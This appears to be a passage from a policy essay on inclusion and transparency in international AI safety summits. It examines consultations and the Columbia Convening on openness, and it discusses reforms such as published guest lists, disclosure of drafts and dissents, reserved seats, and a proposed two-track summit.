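Safety can stay high on the agenda when the discussion is opened up. Before an international dialogue on AI in summer 2026, organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that most groups ranked safety first and that only governments ranked capacity-building first, which means helping countries develop their own skills and systems.

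However, people may have meant different things by safety. Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* describes a meeting where many participants, particularly from the Global South, took safety to be about biased outputs, discrimination and misinformation. A broad consultation can show that nearly everyone wants safety without showing which dangers they want governments to work on first.

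### The critics' own meeting

Mozilla signed the open letter that complained about Bletchley's guest list. On 19 November 2024 it held a small expert meeting of its own in San Francisco, the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, with Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. Just over 45 people took part (François, Péran et al., 2025, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*).

The organisers had many of the same advantages as other hosts. Twelve people spent six weeks writing a 40-page background paper before the rest met to discuss it. The organisers had also declared their position a year earlier, in a letter with more than 1,800 signatures that called openness "an antidote not a poison". The participants concluded that openness can make AI safer. Four of the paper's 20 authors worked for Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, and the last three benefit if governments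 treat models that anyone can download favourably.

The conclusion may still be right, and Mozilla's complaint about Bletchley may still be sincere. A research meeting has less need to represent the public than a summit of governments. But François and colleagues say the work informed parts of the Paris summit, so the meeting had a route to governments. Critics of closed meetings evidently also find it useful to gather a few dozen knowledgeable people and give them a draft.

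The hosts were more open about the meeting than many others. They named the authors, their employers and the funders, and published the results. The authors also listed the field's shortcomings, including that the communities most affected by AI had too few ways to take part.

### Publishing names, money, drafts and dissents

Publishing the guest list is the easiest reform, but it has to happen earlier than it did for Bletchley. Publishing it a month ahead would give groups left off it time to ask for a place and the host time to answer. The 2026 Singapore text lists its contributors, which helps readers judge the text but comes too late to change who attended the meeting.

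The drawback is that some people may refuse to come, most likely officials from rival states. Organisers could allow a few unnamed guests and publish how many there were. They could also let people apply. FAR.AI did this for its *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* in September 2026, which was closed to the public and followed the Chatham House Rule but accepted applications from anyone interested. The host still decided whom to admit, but it heard from people it had not thought of inviting.

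Disclosing the funding has even fewer drawbacks. It would help readers spot a conflict of interest, though it wouldn't show whether the money affected the text. The main objection is that a donor who wants to remain anonymous might not give.

Drafts would be the most useful documents to publish because they show which sentences were removed, as the red lines were from the EU's ethics guidelines. Publishing them is also the most likely to make participants cautious. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay is a possible compromise, but it is too long for AI. The public would not see the Bletchley drafts until November 2028. A host could instead publish the drafts with the final text and attribute changes to sectors rather than people, such as "two company members asked for this". That would protect individuals in a group of 50, but a sole union representative would still be identifiable. If Calomiris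 is right about the Federal Reserve, some participants would also start settling the wording before there was an official draft.

Recording dissent would solve the problem of the missing objector at FAR.AI. Some organisers already do a weak version of this. After a closed workshop in Singapore in December 2024, Concordia AI published a summary warning that participants did not necessarily endorse all of it. This protects the participants, but readers cannot tell which points were disputed. A vote count for each point, with a short statement from the minority, would be much more informative and would not require names.

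An expert meeting can record its participants' objections with little drawback beyond a less impressive text. This is harder for governments, because ministers who must record their objections may exaggerate them for an audience at home, and a declaration with six reservations attached may not seem worth signing.

### Reserved seats

A host could reserve places for groups that would otherwise be missing, such as unions or people from poorer countries. The trade evidence gives some reason to expect this to matter, since private deals were less lopsided when third parties took part. But this is only an analogy, because a government that joins a trade dispute has its own exports at stake and lawyers to defend them, while a campaigner at a summit may have seven minutes to speak.

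Outside members therefore need some power. Velasco and colleagues warn that outside members of a steering committee achieve little if they are "merely token participants". It would help if they received the draft at the same time as everyone else and had the right to propose amendments. Outside groups should also choose their own representatives, because a host who picks the union official can pick an agreeable one.

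Reserved seats would make meetings larger and probably slower. Someone would also have to decide which groups deserve a seat, and every choice would leave out others with a fair claim.

### A summit with two tracks

Velasco and colleagues proposed a more ambitious solution in 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. They would keep the annual summits but split them into two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of countries would negotiate on the most advanced AI, with the leading companies present, perhaps as observers. In Track 2, a wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public interest.

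The plan would limit what a single host can do. Countries would qualify for Track 1 under published criteria, such as their AI capabilities or the companies based there, instead of waiting for an invitation. Three successive hosts would work together on a multi-year agenda, so a new government could not easily drop a subject that the previous one had started. The main drawback is less flexibility, and Velasco and colleagues admit that leaders may put less effort into a summit they can't shape.

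The more inclusive design does less for people who are already excluded. The proposed Track 1 has 16 possible members, none of them from Africa or Latin America. Thirteen of the governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration, including Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, would move to Track 2. Track 1 would choose the hosts and run the steering committee, and the proposal recommends concentrating political declarations there. Those thirteen governments would have less influence than they had in 2023.

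Those countries may well have different risks in mind. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, point out that the African Union's strategy includes environmental damage and threats to African values among its main categories of risk. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by level of risk. A group of 16 without an African member could easily overlook the water that data centres use in a dry region.

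People with a lot of relevant experience wrote the proposal, and people who had organised earlier summits attended a workshop for it. The writers came from universities, research institutes, non-profits and Google DeepMind, but none was listed as working for a trade union or a human rights group. That may help to explain why the first complaint in the 2023 open letter might still have no obvious place on the programme. Software that dismisses warehouse workers is usually too simple for a track on advanced AI, and it fits poorly in one devoted mainly to AI's opportunities.
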